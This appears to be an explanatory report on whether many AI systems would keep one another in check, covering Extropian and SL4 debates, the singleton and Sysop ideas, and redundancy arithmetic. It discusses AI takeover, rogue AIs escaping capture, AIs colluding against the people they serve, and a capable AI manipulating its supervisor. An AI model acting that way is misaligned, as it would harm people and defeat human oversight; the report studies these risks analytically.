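# Would many AI systems keep one another in check? The debate from the Extropians list to open-weight models

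## The question and the terms it uses

Since the late 1990s, people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence have disagreed about whether the world would be safer with one AI system far more capable than any human or with many. Some hold that several systems are safer because if one fails, the others can detect, outvote or stop it. This report calls that the checking claim. Their opponents hold that each additional powerful AI is another chance of catastrophe, which this report calls the multiplication claim. Both sides use simple probability and calculate correctly, but they have different dangers in mind.

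In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "singleton" to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top level, which may be an AI, a government or another structure. A multipolar outcome is a lasting situation in which several AI systems, or several groups that control them, hold comparable power. The word "lasting" matters because Hoffman's *Paths to singleton* treats a singleton as very likely to endure once it exists, while a multipolar world might or might not. The term "unipolar" covers very different outcomes. The forum post *Multipolar AI is Underrated* uses it for both a government project that absorbs the leading laboratories and an AI that escapes everyone's control.

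Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The historian Michael Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, distinguishes a hard takeoff, which is swift and radical, from a soft one, which is slow and incremental. A takeoff is "local" if one project pulls ahead of everyone else. An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers or users did not intend. In most of what follows, a system "fails" when it is misaligned and acts on its unintended goals, though the same arithmetic applies to a system that a malicious person uses to do harm.

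### The arithmetic behind the two claims

The logic of the checking claim comes from engineering. The website Farnam Street quotes the political scientist Jonathan Bendor's example of a car with two separate brake circuits, either of which can stop it. If each circuit has a 1 in 10 chance of failing, and one failing does not change the other's chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in 100.

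In the general case, each of n systems fails with probability p, independently of the rest. If harm requires all of them to fail, the risk is p^n. If one failure is enough, the risk is 1 − (1 − p)^n, because each system behaves with probability 1 − p and all n behave with probability (1 − p)^n.

If p = 0.1 and n = 5, a single system has a 10% risk of failing. The risk that all five fail is 0.001%, and the risk that at least one fails is 41%. Compared with a single system, having five therefore cuts the danger by a factor of ten thousand if harm requires all of them to fail, but multiplies it by about four if one failure is enough.

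Suppose now that 30% of each system's failures come from a cause shared by all five, such as a flaw in training data that every developer used. Each system still fails 10% of the time, but three of those ten percentage points now come from a single event that makes all five fail. The risk that all five fail rises to about 3%, some three thousand times the earlier figure. The risk that at least one fails drops a little, because failures now coincide more often.

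| Harm occurs if | One system | Five systems, independent failures | Five systems, 30% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| all fail | 10% | 0.001% | 3.0% |
| a majority fail | 10% | 0.9% | 3.3% |
| at least one fails | 10% | 41% | 33% |

If the five systems shared every cause of failure, as perfect copies would, they would count as one system for this purpose, and every cell in the table would be 10%.

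The disagreement is over whether one failure is enough for catastrophe, whether failures are independent, and whether the systems are of comparable strength. Comparable strength is built into the formulas, which count every system as equal.

### Whether one failure is enough

Whether AI systems would keep one another in check depends partly on how people arrange them. If several models must agree before anything happens, many of them must fail before harm occurs. A talk on *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* presented a method that combines the outputs of several models and sometimes abstains from answering. The method has a safety guarantee as long as a majority of the models are good, but the speaker had no answer for how to obtain good models. If each system can instead act on the world without the others' agreement, the others can respond only afterward, and the outcome depends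 heavily on whether responding is easier than attacking.

The offence-defence balance is whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more when both have it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, says that harms become more frequent or more severe as the balance shifts toward offence. The balance may differ between fields. The report leaves open which side AI will favour in cyberattacks, but in biosecurity it cites one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage and that AI may increase it. A person could therefore consistently accept the checking claim for computer networks and the multiplication claim for pathogens.

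One failure can be enough to cause harm even when every actor means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered a group of altruistic agents, each able to take a far-reaching step alone. If each acts on its own judgment, someone will take the step more often than is good for everyone, because only one agent has to overrate it. If five such agents each have an independent 10% chance of mistaking a harmful step for a good one, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is 41%, the same figure as in the table.

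An older version of the whole argument concerned guards at American nuclear facilities, which many experts wanted to increase after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Scott Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that extra guards could increase the risk they were meant to reduce, partly because a larger force is more likely to include someone working with the terrorists. This is the multiplication claim. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, granted the point and answered with the checking claim. If five guards face three attackers, one traitor among the five probably means serious trouble, but one among twenty should make little difference. A larger force can also require that nobody handle anything critical alone.

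Sagan also thought that guards might slack off as their number grew. In his illustration, each extra guard subtracts 15 percentage points from everyone's effectiveness, and the force becomes useless at six. Bunn kept the 15% but multiplied instead of subtracting, and the collapse disappeared. "From first principles alone, we have no basis for judging the answers," he wrote, and he recommended collecting data from mock attacks. The same caution applies to AI, because systems that watch one another also affect one another, and a formula for brake circuits doesn't account for that.

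A thought experiment by the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein shows how much depends on the number of good systems required. They imagine that only one in ten superintelligent AIs turns out to be aligned with human values. If there were a single superintelligence, it would have a 10% chance of being aligned. In a large population, about a tenth of the systems would be aligned, and these would act as humanity's advocates, perhaps by forming coalitions as small states do to gain influence over large ones. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer the large population.

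With five systems, the chance that at least one is aligned is 41%, which supports their conclusion. The chance that a majority is aligned is 0.9%, far below the 10% chance that a single system is aligned. Their conclusion therefore requires that a minority of aligned systems be enough, which they acknowledge by referring to a "critical mass". They also acknowledge that a long war among the systems could destroy humanity, even if humanity took no part and many of the systems were aligned.

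### Whether the systems fail independently

The 3% in the table is the probability of what engineers call a common cause failure. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, a set of university lecture slides, defines this as two or more items failing within a specified time because of a single shared cause. Jones (2025) pointed out in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a presentation for NASA, that redundancy cannot bring the total risk below the probability of that cause, and that going beyond two or three identical units usually gains little. In the example above, with 30% of failures shared, the risk that all fail is 3.5% for two systems, 3.04% for three and 3.00% for five.

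Jones says common causes usually account for about a tenth of all failures in engineered systems. At that rate, five systems would all fail together 1% of the time, a thousand times the rate if their failures were independent. AI systems may not resemble spacecraft parts in this respect, and researchers have begun to measure how often different models make the same mistakes. "Correlated failure" is the usual term in the AI debate for several systems failing together because they share a cause, such as similar training data or methods.

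Jones's remedy is diversity, meaning different technologies, different manufacturers, and no shared control or power supply. Some advocates of many AIs also propose diversity. King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* describes a scheme in which AI systems with differing goals and values compete and cooperate, none of them dominates, and the rest counterbalance any that turns harmful. This requires much more than a large number of systems. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, treats homogeneity (how alike AI systems are) and polarity (how concentrated power is among them) as separate features of a takeoff. Power could be spread over a dozen systems that are nearly identical. When such systems confirm one another's answers, they may amount to what Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* calls "the same agent wearing different labels".

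People who want only one AI can also use redundancy. Its developers can combine several safety methods so that one catches what another misses. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai examine whether those methods share the same weaknesses. The chance that all the methods fail together is calculated in the same way as the chance that several AIs all fail together.

The checks can also fail together through collusion. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, define collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. In this debate, it means AI systems cooperating against the interests of the people they are meant to serve. Unlike a shared flaw, collusion can involve a checker that works properly but cooperates with the system it is meant to check. It can also arise without developers intending it. Hammond and colleagues cite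 a study of German petrol stations, many of which adopted price-setting algorithms from 2017. Margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing stations, apparently because the algorithms had learned not to undercut each other.

### Whether the systems are of comparable strength

The blog post *"Redundant" AI alignment* drops the assumption that every system counts equally. It supposes that someone has largely worked out how to align a superhuman AI, and that n of them run for different people in the hope that the others will rein in any that gets out of control. Each AI has a capability x and a probability p(x) of turning against humanity. The others stop it if their joint power to capture it exceeds its own capability, so the result depends on how individual capabilities add up.

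Suppose they do not add up at all, and only a stronger AI can stop a failing one. Then nothing can stop the strongest AI, and the risk of catastrophe is the risk that it fails. If p is 10% for every system, the risk is 10% whether there is one AI or a hundred. If p rises with capability, extra systems increase the risk, because the strongest of a hundred will tend to be stronger than the strongest of five. A commenter on *Redundant AI alignment*, the version on the forum LessWrong, gave a reason to expect p to rise: a more capable AI considers more possible actions, and is more likely to find one that manipulates its human supervisor.

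At the other extreme, the AIs combine their capabilities without loss. If the rogue has capability 10 and four others have 3 each, the four have 12 together and stop it. The model then adds a penalty for working together, dividing the total for M cooperating systems by M^c. With c = 0.5, the four's combined capability falls by half to 6, and the rogue escapes. Once c reaches 1, joining forces never helps, and only the strongest system matters, as in the earlier case. A last parameter allows for escape being easier than capture, since an AI planning to break out can choose when to act.

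The author ran the model on guessed values, with an average failure probability of 5%. While the systems were still fairly close in capability, ten of them kept the risk of catastrophe at 15% or less with 95% confidence, and two hundred lowered it to about 1%. After a long period of compounding improvement widened the gaps, a risk above 10% remained quite likely even with two hundred systems. The author concluded that redundancy would probably help at first and then become less effective. The percentages depend on the guesses, and the author notes that the model leaves out correlated capabilities and conspiracies among the AIs. The case where only the strongest system matters doesn't depend on guesses, though, and it is the most difficult one for the claim that AI systems would keep one another in check.

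A head start can matter as much as greater strength. In a second part of their argument, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model two AIs, of which the first to complete its takeoff attacks the other as soon as it can. Only one survives if the attack takes less time than the second system's lag plus the time it needs to build a defence. Suppose an attack takes ten days, a defence takes eight, and the second system starts three days late. Although the defence takes less time than the attack, it is ready a day too late. The length of the takeoff doesn't affect the result, because the model assumes it is the same for both systems. The model is pessimistic, since it assumes that the leader always attacks and rules out bargaining, but it shows how a short lead could prevent a multipolar outcome from forming.

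### Many systems, many developers, many users

This leaves open what n counts. "Many" can mean many AI systems, many developers or many people with access, and each can grow without the others. Hammond and colleagues observe that one company can run a single trained model as millions of instances, so many systems can come from one developer. Different companies can also train on much the same data by much the same methods, in which case their systems may share many of the same flaws.

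Access to AI can spread without any new models. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model, while a closed model is reachable only through its developer's service. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) credits open release with reducing dependence on any single point of failure. It also warns that when a few open models underlie a large share of applications, a flaw in one model spreads to all the applications built on it, and the developer cannot make anyone install the fix. Release is also irreversible, so the number of people with access can rise but not fall. In practice, fewer people can run the largest models than can download them, because running them requires costly hardware and expertise.

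The number that matters depends on the risk. For misuse, it is the number of people able to misuse a model. For misalignment, it is the number of systems with separate causes of failure, and for tyranny, it is the number of independent groups in control.

The word "multipolar" also varies in meaning. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses it in a plan for deterrence among rival states, whereas Chatham House, the London policy institute, applies it to an AI industry that one or two actors cannot easily dominate. The meaning of "many" has varied too, from one decade to another. The argument on the mailing lists of around 2000 was mostly about many minds. The investors and researchers who founded OpenAI in 2015 were thinking of many people holding the technology. The open-weights dispute of 2026 concerns both the number of developers and the number of people with access, and people often refer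 to both in the same sentence.

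## The Extropians list, 1997 to 2001: one guardian AI or a diversity of minds

Much of the early argument about one AI or many took place on the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. *The Extropian Creed*, a profile of the movement, dates its magazine *Extropy*, which Max More co-edited, to 1988 and the email list to 1991. The forum post *a double feature on the extropians* lists Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky among the prominent members. The two members who matter most here are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Anders Sandberg, who often disagreed. Yudkowsky wrote for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit that hoped to build a benevolent superintelligence, and Sandberg wrote from a university address in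 Stockholm. A quarter of a century later, the two debated AI online with More and Natasha Vita-More, as Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reports.

Most Extropians leaned libertarian. McClellan (1995), in *The Tomorrow People*, told readers of the British newspaper the Observer that they wanted to privatise the oceans and the air. When Tim Maroney (2001), in *Re: Herding Extropycats*, complained of "by-the-book fanboy libertarianism" on the list, a British member replied that it had been like that since 1991 or 1992. People who already thought governments held back research saw a superintelligence that policed everybody as a government that nobody could vote out or move away from.

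They also described great intelligence with nobody in charge. In September 1998 Hanson organised a discussion of the Singularity, the novelist Vernor Vinge's term for the point at which smarter-than-human minds make further progress hard for humans to understand. In one of the *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), Damien Sullivan argued that the market economy was already a superintelligence. Its companies form, merge and dissolve, and together they produce things like the Boeing 747, which no single person fully understands. Vinge, who took part, thought the most likely future was a very hard takeoff from finely distributed systems, so he didn't think a sudden takeoff had to come from a single machine.

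### A taste for diversity and an argument about redundancy

In August 1997, members of the list were comparing possible Singularities. In one, a small elite with nanotechnology (machines that build things atom by atom) leaves everyone else behind. In another, all minds merge. The third was a "cambrian explosion" of new kinds of beings, named after the burst of new animal forms more than 500 million years ago. Forrest Bishop picked the explosion, and Sandberg (1997), in *Re: Sandberg 1, Yudkowsky 0*, agreed: "Diversity is FUN!" This preference was a matter of taste, unrelated to safety. In the same message, Sandberg admitted to having nothing against joining a ruling elite.

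But there was already a safety argument for leaving technology in many hands. Grant (1997), in *POLITICS: Re: Avoiding nuclear anarchy*, told Bostrom that using force to suppress a technology gives people a false sense of security, which keeps them from building realistic defences. Small groups of fanatics could still develop the technology, and the world would then have no protection against them.

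The next year, Sandberg made his own argument from safety in a dispute about how a superintelligence would be organised internally. In *SI: Singleton and programming*, Yudkowsky (1998) guessed that a superintelligence would contain no duplicated calculations, and thought that perfect efficiency would require a single entity "among all the races of all the Universes". Sandberg objected that efficiency has to include robustness, since the only copy of a skill may be damaged or out of reach. He added that nature contains no monoliths, and Yudkowsky replied that it contains no web browsers either.

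Sandberg and Yudkowsky then argued about whether the human race needed five billion copies of the ability to walk. Sandberg said it did, because otherwise a fault at the central server would cripple everyone at once. Yudkowsky asked why all five billion copies couldn't fail in the same way. He suggested that if a superintelligence did need redundancy, several separate algorithms might serve it better than duplicates, and that even against an ordinary communications fault, five copies should be as good as five billion. He was right that copies can share a cause of failure, as engineers also point out. But by suggesting separate algorithms he conceded something to Sandberg, because they are a form of diversity.

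### The word "singleton"

Bostrom joined the same discussion two days later. In his message, *Re: SI: Singleton and programming* (1998), he said he was still looking for a really good definition of a singleton. He was sure that it did not imply "a unity of mind", because a singleton could be one mind or contain many independent ones, including human minds. He meant something closer to efficiency on a global scale. He said the concept did not specify what the efficiency was for, and that a singleton could adopt any of many goals, including letting humans and their successors pursue their own goals without coercion.

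He took his example of a world without a singleton from Hanson's paper "Burning the Cosmic Commons", which modelled a race to colonise space. Colonists who conserve resources fall behind those who burn theirs to go faster, so the fastest burners set the pace and the race uses up much of what made space worth colonising. Everyone might prefer a slower expansion, but no colonist can bring it about alone.

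*What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom's write-up of remarks he had published in 2002, sets two conditions for a singleton. The agency at the top must be able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside. It must also control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine could meet both conditions. So could a moral code that spreads to everyone because its followers reward one another and punish outsiders, provided that it produces globally coordinated action.

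That last example complicates the claim that many AIs would keep one another in check. If a population of AIs agreed on rules, watched one another and reliably stopped every violator, it might be a singleton in Bostrom's sense. Sandberg's explosion of new beings could also happen inside a singleton, because Bostrom's definition excludes only disagreement over who has the final say.

Bostrom's case for a singleton rests on coordination problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve. The clearest example is an arms race, which can end in a war fought with nanotechnological weapons and is expensive even when no war follows. The race to colonise space is another. He also feared that evolution among competing beings could have dreadful results, and a singleton could change which traits succeed. Wilson (2004), in *Re: The Future of Human Evolution*, quotes him as saying he had left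 an essay on this danger half-written since 2001.

Bostrom also argued from inequality. One state, group or person might gain a decisive lead in superintelligence or nanotechnology and use it to harm everyone else or seize their resources. He conceded that the winner might then form a singleton, so the danger he described is partly a singleton of the wrong kind. He proposed creating a better singleton first, which could share the benefits more fairly. That helps only if people can build the good singleton in time and tell it from a bad one.

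Bostrom acknowledged that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad with it. In a divided world, a failing state may lose out to competitors, its people may emigrate, its neighbours may intervene, and better ideas may arrive from abroad. A singleton would have no outside societies to provide these checks, so a good one might preserve different societies within itself. Trying to impose a singleton by force on a world of strong rivals could also be dangerous. He still thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form one, partly because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and international organisations.

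### The Sysop Scenario

Yudkowsky was proposing a particular example of the category Bostrom was defining. A sysop, or system operator, runs a shared computer system, and Yudkowsky's Sysop would be a superintelligence that ran all the matter in the Solar System in the same way. In March 2000 he defended the idea on the list against a member called den Otter, who wanted people to upload themselves (move their minds into computers) and then improve themselves gradually. Den Otter argued that uploads could outsmart one another or strike deals, but that a human could do neither with a superhuman AI.

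Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, answered that people would not stay equal in power long enough to bargain. Runaway self-improvement would keep them from advancing at the same pace, and the first to rewrite their own source code would become "the One Power". That person would also immediately see the need to write a Sysop before anyone else did. On this view, a lasting balance among many powers was impossible, and people could influence only which single power they got. He accepted a range of 10% to 70% for his plan's chance of success and called it the best chance that his actions could affect.

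Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (June 2001) gave the full version of the scenario. "Friendly AI" was his term for an AI whose goals are reliably good for humanity. He hoped that the first such AI to pass human level would act as a "Transition Guide" and decide what to do with its power. He expected it to develop nanotechnology, turn itself into a Sysop or build one, and spread tiny machines over the Earth. It would then let each person choose either to stay on Earth or to upload and receive a six-billionth share of the Solar System.

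People could do as they liked with the matter they owned, as long as they did not use it against anyone else. Anyone who tried to turn their share into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would get an "illegal operation" error. Yudkowsky admitted that this sounded like a child's fantasy, but he offered it to show that an all-powerful system need not be intrusive. People who wanted different laws could live under different virtual operating systems, but the Sysop would still step in if somebody used one to create and abuse another mind.

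Yudkowsky reached this by asking what would go wrong without a Sysop. He borrowed a setting from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which trillions of uploaded minds live in separate communities called polises, and imagined each new superintelligence founding its own polis. In the sample run he wrote out, most of the AIs are good and two evil ones keep to themselves, but the fifteenth is an evil aggressor that swallows everyone who has no superintelligence to protect them. He wrote that anyone who keeps turning over cards will reach the ace of spades. If each card is returned and the deck reshuffled before the next draw, the ace is more likely than not to have appeared by the thirty-sixth card.

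This is the multiplication claim, which is only half of Yudkowsky's argument. The rest depends on whether offence or defence has the advantage at the limit of technology, and he wrote that "It could go either way." If attackers have the advantage, one aggressor is enough to destroy the others. If defenders have it, a ruler can seal off a polis and torture countless minds inside, and nobody can break in to stop it. Yudkowsky called the second outcome even worse. A Sysop that was there first would prevent both.

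The card story does not quite fit either case. Its aggressor cannot touch people behind the "impregnable defenses" of an existing superintelligence, so the earlier good AIs survive with their citizens, and the victims are people who had no protector yet. The story also assumes that the chance of a bad AI never falls far, however many good ones already exist to inspect newcomers. The Sysop is drawn from the same deck, so it could be bad too. Yudkowsky's answer to this was to get the first AI right by design, the subject of most of *Creating Friendly AI*.

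He thought the desirability of a Sysop was a factual question for a Friendly AI to settle, and he did not ask programmers to build one. If it turned out that no single entity could be trusted with power, or that relying on just one was unsafe, a Friendly AI would have to choose many independent civilisations instead.

He doubted the statement about power because he thought people were reasoning from human nature. Humans often abuse power and resent their rulers, he argued, because for millions of years tribal politics decided who got food and mates. People also evolved to believe that they seek power for the good of the tribe, because sincere belief is more persuasive than lying. An AI without that history would have no reason to favour itself over "an arbitrarily selected tadpole", and no buried resentment to make it revolt. If he is right, much of the usual case for checks and balances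 does not apply to AI, because people designed them to restrain other people.

Yudkowsky still thought AI could be dangerous, since it could exterminate humanity without resenting it. He observed that an AI with any goal, even building a 200-foot cheesecake, has reason to cooperate with its approximate equals, because they can help or hurt it. That reason disappears once the AI is far stronger than they are. This limits what den Otter's bargaining could achieve. It also makes a balance among AIs less reassuring, since the balance might last only while they were roughly equal. Yudkowsky was picturing a mind that programmers write from scratch. Current language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so their lack of an evolutionary past is weaker evidence that they lack human failings.

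Two of his arguments about the number of AIs or projects fit less well with the Sysop. For people who expected a slow takeoff, he suggested building the Friendly AIs first and only then experimenting with more humanlike ones, "knowing that there are other AIs around to help if something goes wrong". This is the claim that AIs would keep one another in check, on the condition that the first ones are good. Elsewhere he considered a future in which computing power is so plentiful that a project could win by skipping the work of making its AI Friendly. He thought humanity might survive that future with ten leading projects, but not with a hundred. If each project had a 1% chance of skipping that work, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 10% with ten projects and 63% with a hundred.

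### "Sysops and enlightened despots"

The list's best-known exchange on the Sysop grew out of an argument about stem cells. On August 1, 2001, a member who signed as Reason complained about American restrictions on research and described the paradox that a free society must leave people free to organise against freedom, and can stop them only by becoming less free. Brian Atkins, a director of the Singularity Institute, suggested in *Re: Stem Cell Debate* (2001) that technology might offer a way out, and mentioned the Sysop. Eugene Leitl joked that he preferred the Santa scenario, with reindeer. When Atkins called the Sysop "pretty well accepted", Sandberg gave a "Groupthink warning" and pointed out that only a very small group, who spent much of their time talking to each other, had accepted it.

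On August 3 Atkins wrote that he did not want to spend his life defending himself against everyone who couldn't be trusted with nanotechnology and AI. "All it takes is one Blight to wipe us out," he wrote, referring to the malevolent superintelligence in Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. He asked what the stable state was "if not Sysop or total death", a question that shaped the debate.

Sandberg (2001) replied in *Re: Sysops and enlightened despots*, "Stable states are dead states." His alternative was an "eternally growing selforganised critical state", in which disasters happen but countermeasures also emerge. The term comes from physics, where the standard example is a sandpile that grows grain by grain until one more grain may move nothing or set off an avalanche. Sandberg did not develop the comparison, and it is less comforting than he made it sound, because only the size of the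 pile limits the size of an avalanche. His argument therefore depends heavily on the word "growing", since civilisation must spread faster than its disasters do. One of his complaints about the Sysop was that it might prevent the dispersal that would let some people survive.

Atkins replied that he hadn't meant stability in that sense. He compared the Sysop to the American constitution, which prevents certain things but does not limit what people build on top of it.

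Sandberg's first objection to the Sysop was that some threats are probably undecidable, meaning that no finite computation can establish whether they are dangerous. The Sysop must then either confine people to the small space of things it can prove safe or let some dangers through. Atkins answered that the Sysop could simulate anything it met, unless the thing was bigger than the Sysop. This answer fails logically, because a simulation shows only what a program has done so far, which in general can't prove that the program will never do harm. But the Sysop might not need proof in advance if it could watch and step in at the moment of attack. Undecidability also doesn't favour Sandberg's side, because a thousand defenders would face the same threats.

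His second objection, which gave the thread its name, was about information. An enlightened despot needs to know accurately what everybody wants, and no human ruler can. An AI ruler would have to process about as much information as the rest of society, and grow whenever anything else became more complex. Society would end up either limiting its own growth or using most of its resources to monitor itself. The economist Friedrich Hayek had made a similar case against central planning. Atkins thought the Sysop needed to match only the intelligence of the most complex being in its territory. It would evaluate each new thing once, remember the result, and post copies of itself wherever they were needed, at a steady cost like that of electricity or government.

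Atkins had the stronger argument as long as the Sysop only prevents attacks, because a police force needs far less information than a planner does. But the copies are a weak point because they would share every flaw of the original, as Yudkowsky had said of the five billion walkers.

Sandberg also worried that the Sysop made transhumanists sound like mad scientists who wanted a computer to rule the world. The idea was simple, like the proposal of the computer scientist Bill Joy, who had warned in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology endangered the human species, and wanted people to give up the dangerous technologies. Both ideas spread easily, whereas Sandberg's own was "complex, messy and hard to analyse". Atkins answered that the institute had already replaced "Sysop" with "Transition Guide" on its website. He saw no reason why a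 messy future should be safer or more desirable, and thought the burden of proof lay as much on Sandberg as on him. The point about the burden of proof was fair, because Sandberg had described a kind of future but given no reason to expect the countermeasures to arrive in time.

Reason objected on political grounds, arguing that people who could not dismantle the Sysop were not free. Reason expected life to go on much as it does now, with everyone using better equipment to guard against untrustworthy neighbours. Atkins answered that the Sysop would coerce only those who tried to coerce others, and that people could still get rid of it by convincing it that its removal was the most Friendly option. That would hardly reassure a libertarian, because the Sysop would still make the decision.

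### Nanotechnology and the single attacker

Sandberg had pointed out that Atkins's question assumed that certain technologies are instantly and thoroughly devastating, and that people can handle them only by keeping them in as few hands as possible. He called both assumptions debatable, but did not say how fast an attack would be or what would stop it.

In August 2001, Robert Bradbury pointed out that people are already at war with tiny self-copying machines, namely germs, and that the immune system usually wins without anyone paying attention. He added that nanotechnology or AI on a threatening scale must give off heat, so others could find it. Brian Atkins asked where he was supposed to get an immune system that worked against a superintelligence. Samantha Atkins, another member, replied to Bradbury that a threat that moves fast enough is unstoppable, however visible it is. She also disputed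 Brian Atkins's premise that all matter must fall under somebody's control.

The Singularity Institute's side relied on a specific forecast about speed. In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky wrote that the ability to solve protein folding would be enough to obtain nanotechnology, with no more delay than commercial laboratories need to make custom DNA and turn it into protein. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020, and no such nanotechnology followed. But Yudkowsky was imagining a superhuman designer, and predicting a protein's shape is easier than designing a working machine out of proteins. AlphaFold's example therefore counts against his timetable more than against the danger itself.

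Atkins made a further assumption when he told Reason that the only way to be fully safe was to be as smart as the smartest individual. He mentioned groups only as attackers who might gang up on one person. He did not consider that weaker parties might combine to defend themselves, as the checking claim assumes they would. He may still have been right, since that depends on how well the weaker parties' abilities add up against a stronger opponent, but he gave no argument for it.

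They also disagreed about how much loss is acceptable. Atkins, when asked, said his case did not depend on instant devastation, and that he would object to a catastrophe that killed 100,000 people. Sandberg accepted that there would be disasters. He later praised the immune system in *Re: FWD: Jaron on 9/11* (2001) as "distributed, pervasive and adaptive", which fits that attitude, because immune systems let a species survive while many individuals die of infections. Atkins asked about people whose defences fail, and about people like the Amish who would never upgrade. Bradbury had already conceded that humans might be an inefficient use of matter in his own stable state of endless upward evolution, so a diversity of minds could last indefinitely without including any humans.

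On August 16, Bradbury proposed a compromise of sorts in *SciAm: nano and cryonics* (2001). He wrote that he would not want to live under any Sysop, "no matter how friendly", but that space had room for both visions, with empty regions set aside as security zones. This would work only if distance protected each side from an attacker on the other.

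## The SL4 list, 2003 to 2004: redundancy against a single point of failure

In February 2000, while he was still arguing with the Extropians, Yudkowsky started a smaller mailing list called SL4, short for "Shock Level 4". He explained that October in *Re: META: How many Transhumanist Moms and Dads?* that a person's shock level measured which ideas they could consider calmly. Someone at level two could think calmly about galactic exploration, and SL4 was for people who could do the same with superintelligence. A long-time member recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that the list split off from the Extropians list, and that its members argued a good deal about whether advanced AI would be safe or dangerous by default.

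The list was closely tied to the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky founded the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins less than six months after the list's first message, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, which announced the list's first live chat, he described SL4 as a "topic focus" list, not a "free speech" list, with a preference for advanced topics over the basics. Many of the participants were the same as before, but Yudkowsky was now the host, and they were discussing the plans of his own institute.

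On the Extropians list, people had objected to the Sysop Scenario mostly because it would give one machine power over everybody. On SL4, the question was more about engineering. If programmers know roughly how to build a Friendly AI but might make a mistake, should they build several?

### Four AIs and a vote

In May 2004, in a thread called "One or more AIs??", Yudkowsky said he could not see what anyone would gain from having several AIs, except a way to avoid the hard part of the problem. Mark Waser, a list member, answered with a story. Yudkowsky (2004) quoted the story and replied to it in *Re: One or more AIs??*.

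In the story, a Friendly AI thinks of an improvement to its own goals, tests it, finds nothing wrong and adopts it. Circumstances then change unexpectedly, and the improvement turns out to be catastrophic for humanity. Three other Friendly AIs, which are in close contact with the first, have not adopted it. They see the situation correctly and outvote the first AI, which is "still mostly Friendly and merely mistaken". It undoes the change, and humanity survives.

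Waser added that good engineering often calls for redundancy, and that suppressing diversity of opinion has gone badly in human history. He told Yudkowsky that "a single point of failure is A REALLY BAD IDEA". Engineers use the phrase for a part whose failure brings down the whole system. It appeared again in a 2026 letter about open-weight models.

This is a clear case of the checking claim, and the arithmetic supports Waser if the AIs make their mistakes independently. If each of the four has a 5% chance of adopting a harmful change, the chance that at least three adopt it is 0.05%, or 1.4% if a two-two tie also counts as a disaster, compared with 5% for a lone AI.

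But Waser doesn't explain why the other three had not adopted the improvement. It had passed its tests, and they shared the first AI's goals and were in constant contact with it, so they would normally have had good reason to copy it. The communication they need for the vote is also the easiest way for the mistake to spread. His scheme needs a rule that some of the AIs wait before adopting improvements, much as software companies send an update to a small share of their users first.

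The story also depends on the mistaken AI giving way. Waser kept it mostly Friendly, so it accepts that the others may be right. If its goals had changed more deeply, it would have judged the vote by its new goals and might have seen no reason to comply. The other three would then have needed the strength and time to stop it before the harm was permanent.

### The messenger made of spare parts

Yudkowsky told Waser that he had already answered the question in a private letter to Eric Drexler, sent on May 9, 2003. In the letter he argued that people draw too sharp a line between groups and individuals because human minds cannot merge. AIs might be able to merge, and then "many minds" and "one mind" could be two descriptions of the same physical system.

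He illustrated this with a culture that sends messages by runner. If any part of a runner's body fails, such as a knee, the heart or the stomach, the message does not arrive, so the culture learns never to trust an urgent message to one runner. Then a new kind of runner appears. Two of them can merge into a single runner with two of every body part, who fails only if both copies of the same part fail. Yudkowsky thought this merged runner was probably "quite a lot more reliable than a dozen independent runners". The culture might still refuse to use it, because the rule against trusting one runner had become instinctive.

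If a runner has k parts and each fails independently with probability p, one runner succeeds with probability (1 − p)^k. A merged pair succeeds with probability (1 − p²)^k, because each part has a spare. For m separate runners, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − (1 − p)^k)^m. With p at 5%, these formulas give the following results.

| Parts in each runner | One runner | Two separate runners | Twelve separate runners | Merged pair |
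|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60% | 84% | over 99.99% | 97.5% |
| 33 | 18% | 33% | 91% | 92% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 7% | 78% |

The merged pair always does better than two separate messengers, as Yudkowsky said it must, because any set of failures that stops the pair would also have stopped both individuals. His claim that it also beats a dozen holds only when the task is hard. With ten parts, most messengers get through, and sending twelve makes success nearly certain. The merged pair overtakes the dozen at 33 parts. At 100 parts, almost every messenger has something broken, so spare parts help much more than extra messengers. Yudkowsky also guessed that four merged messengers might beat a thousand separate ones, and at 100 parts they do, with a success rate of 99.9% compared with 99.7%.

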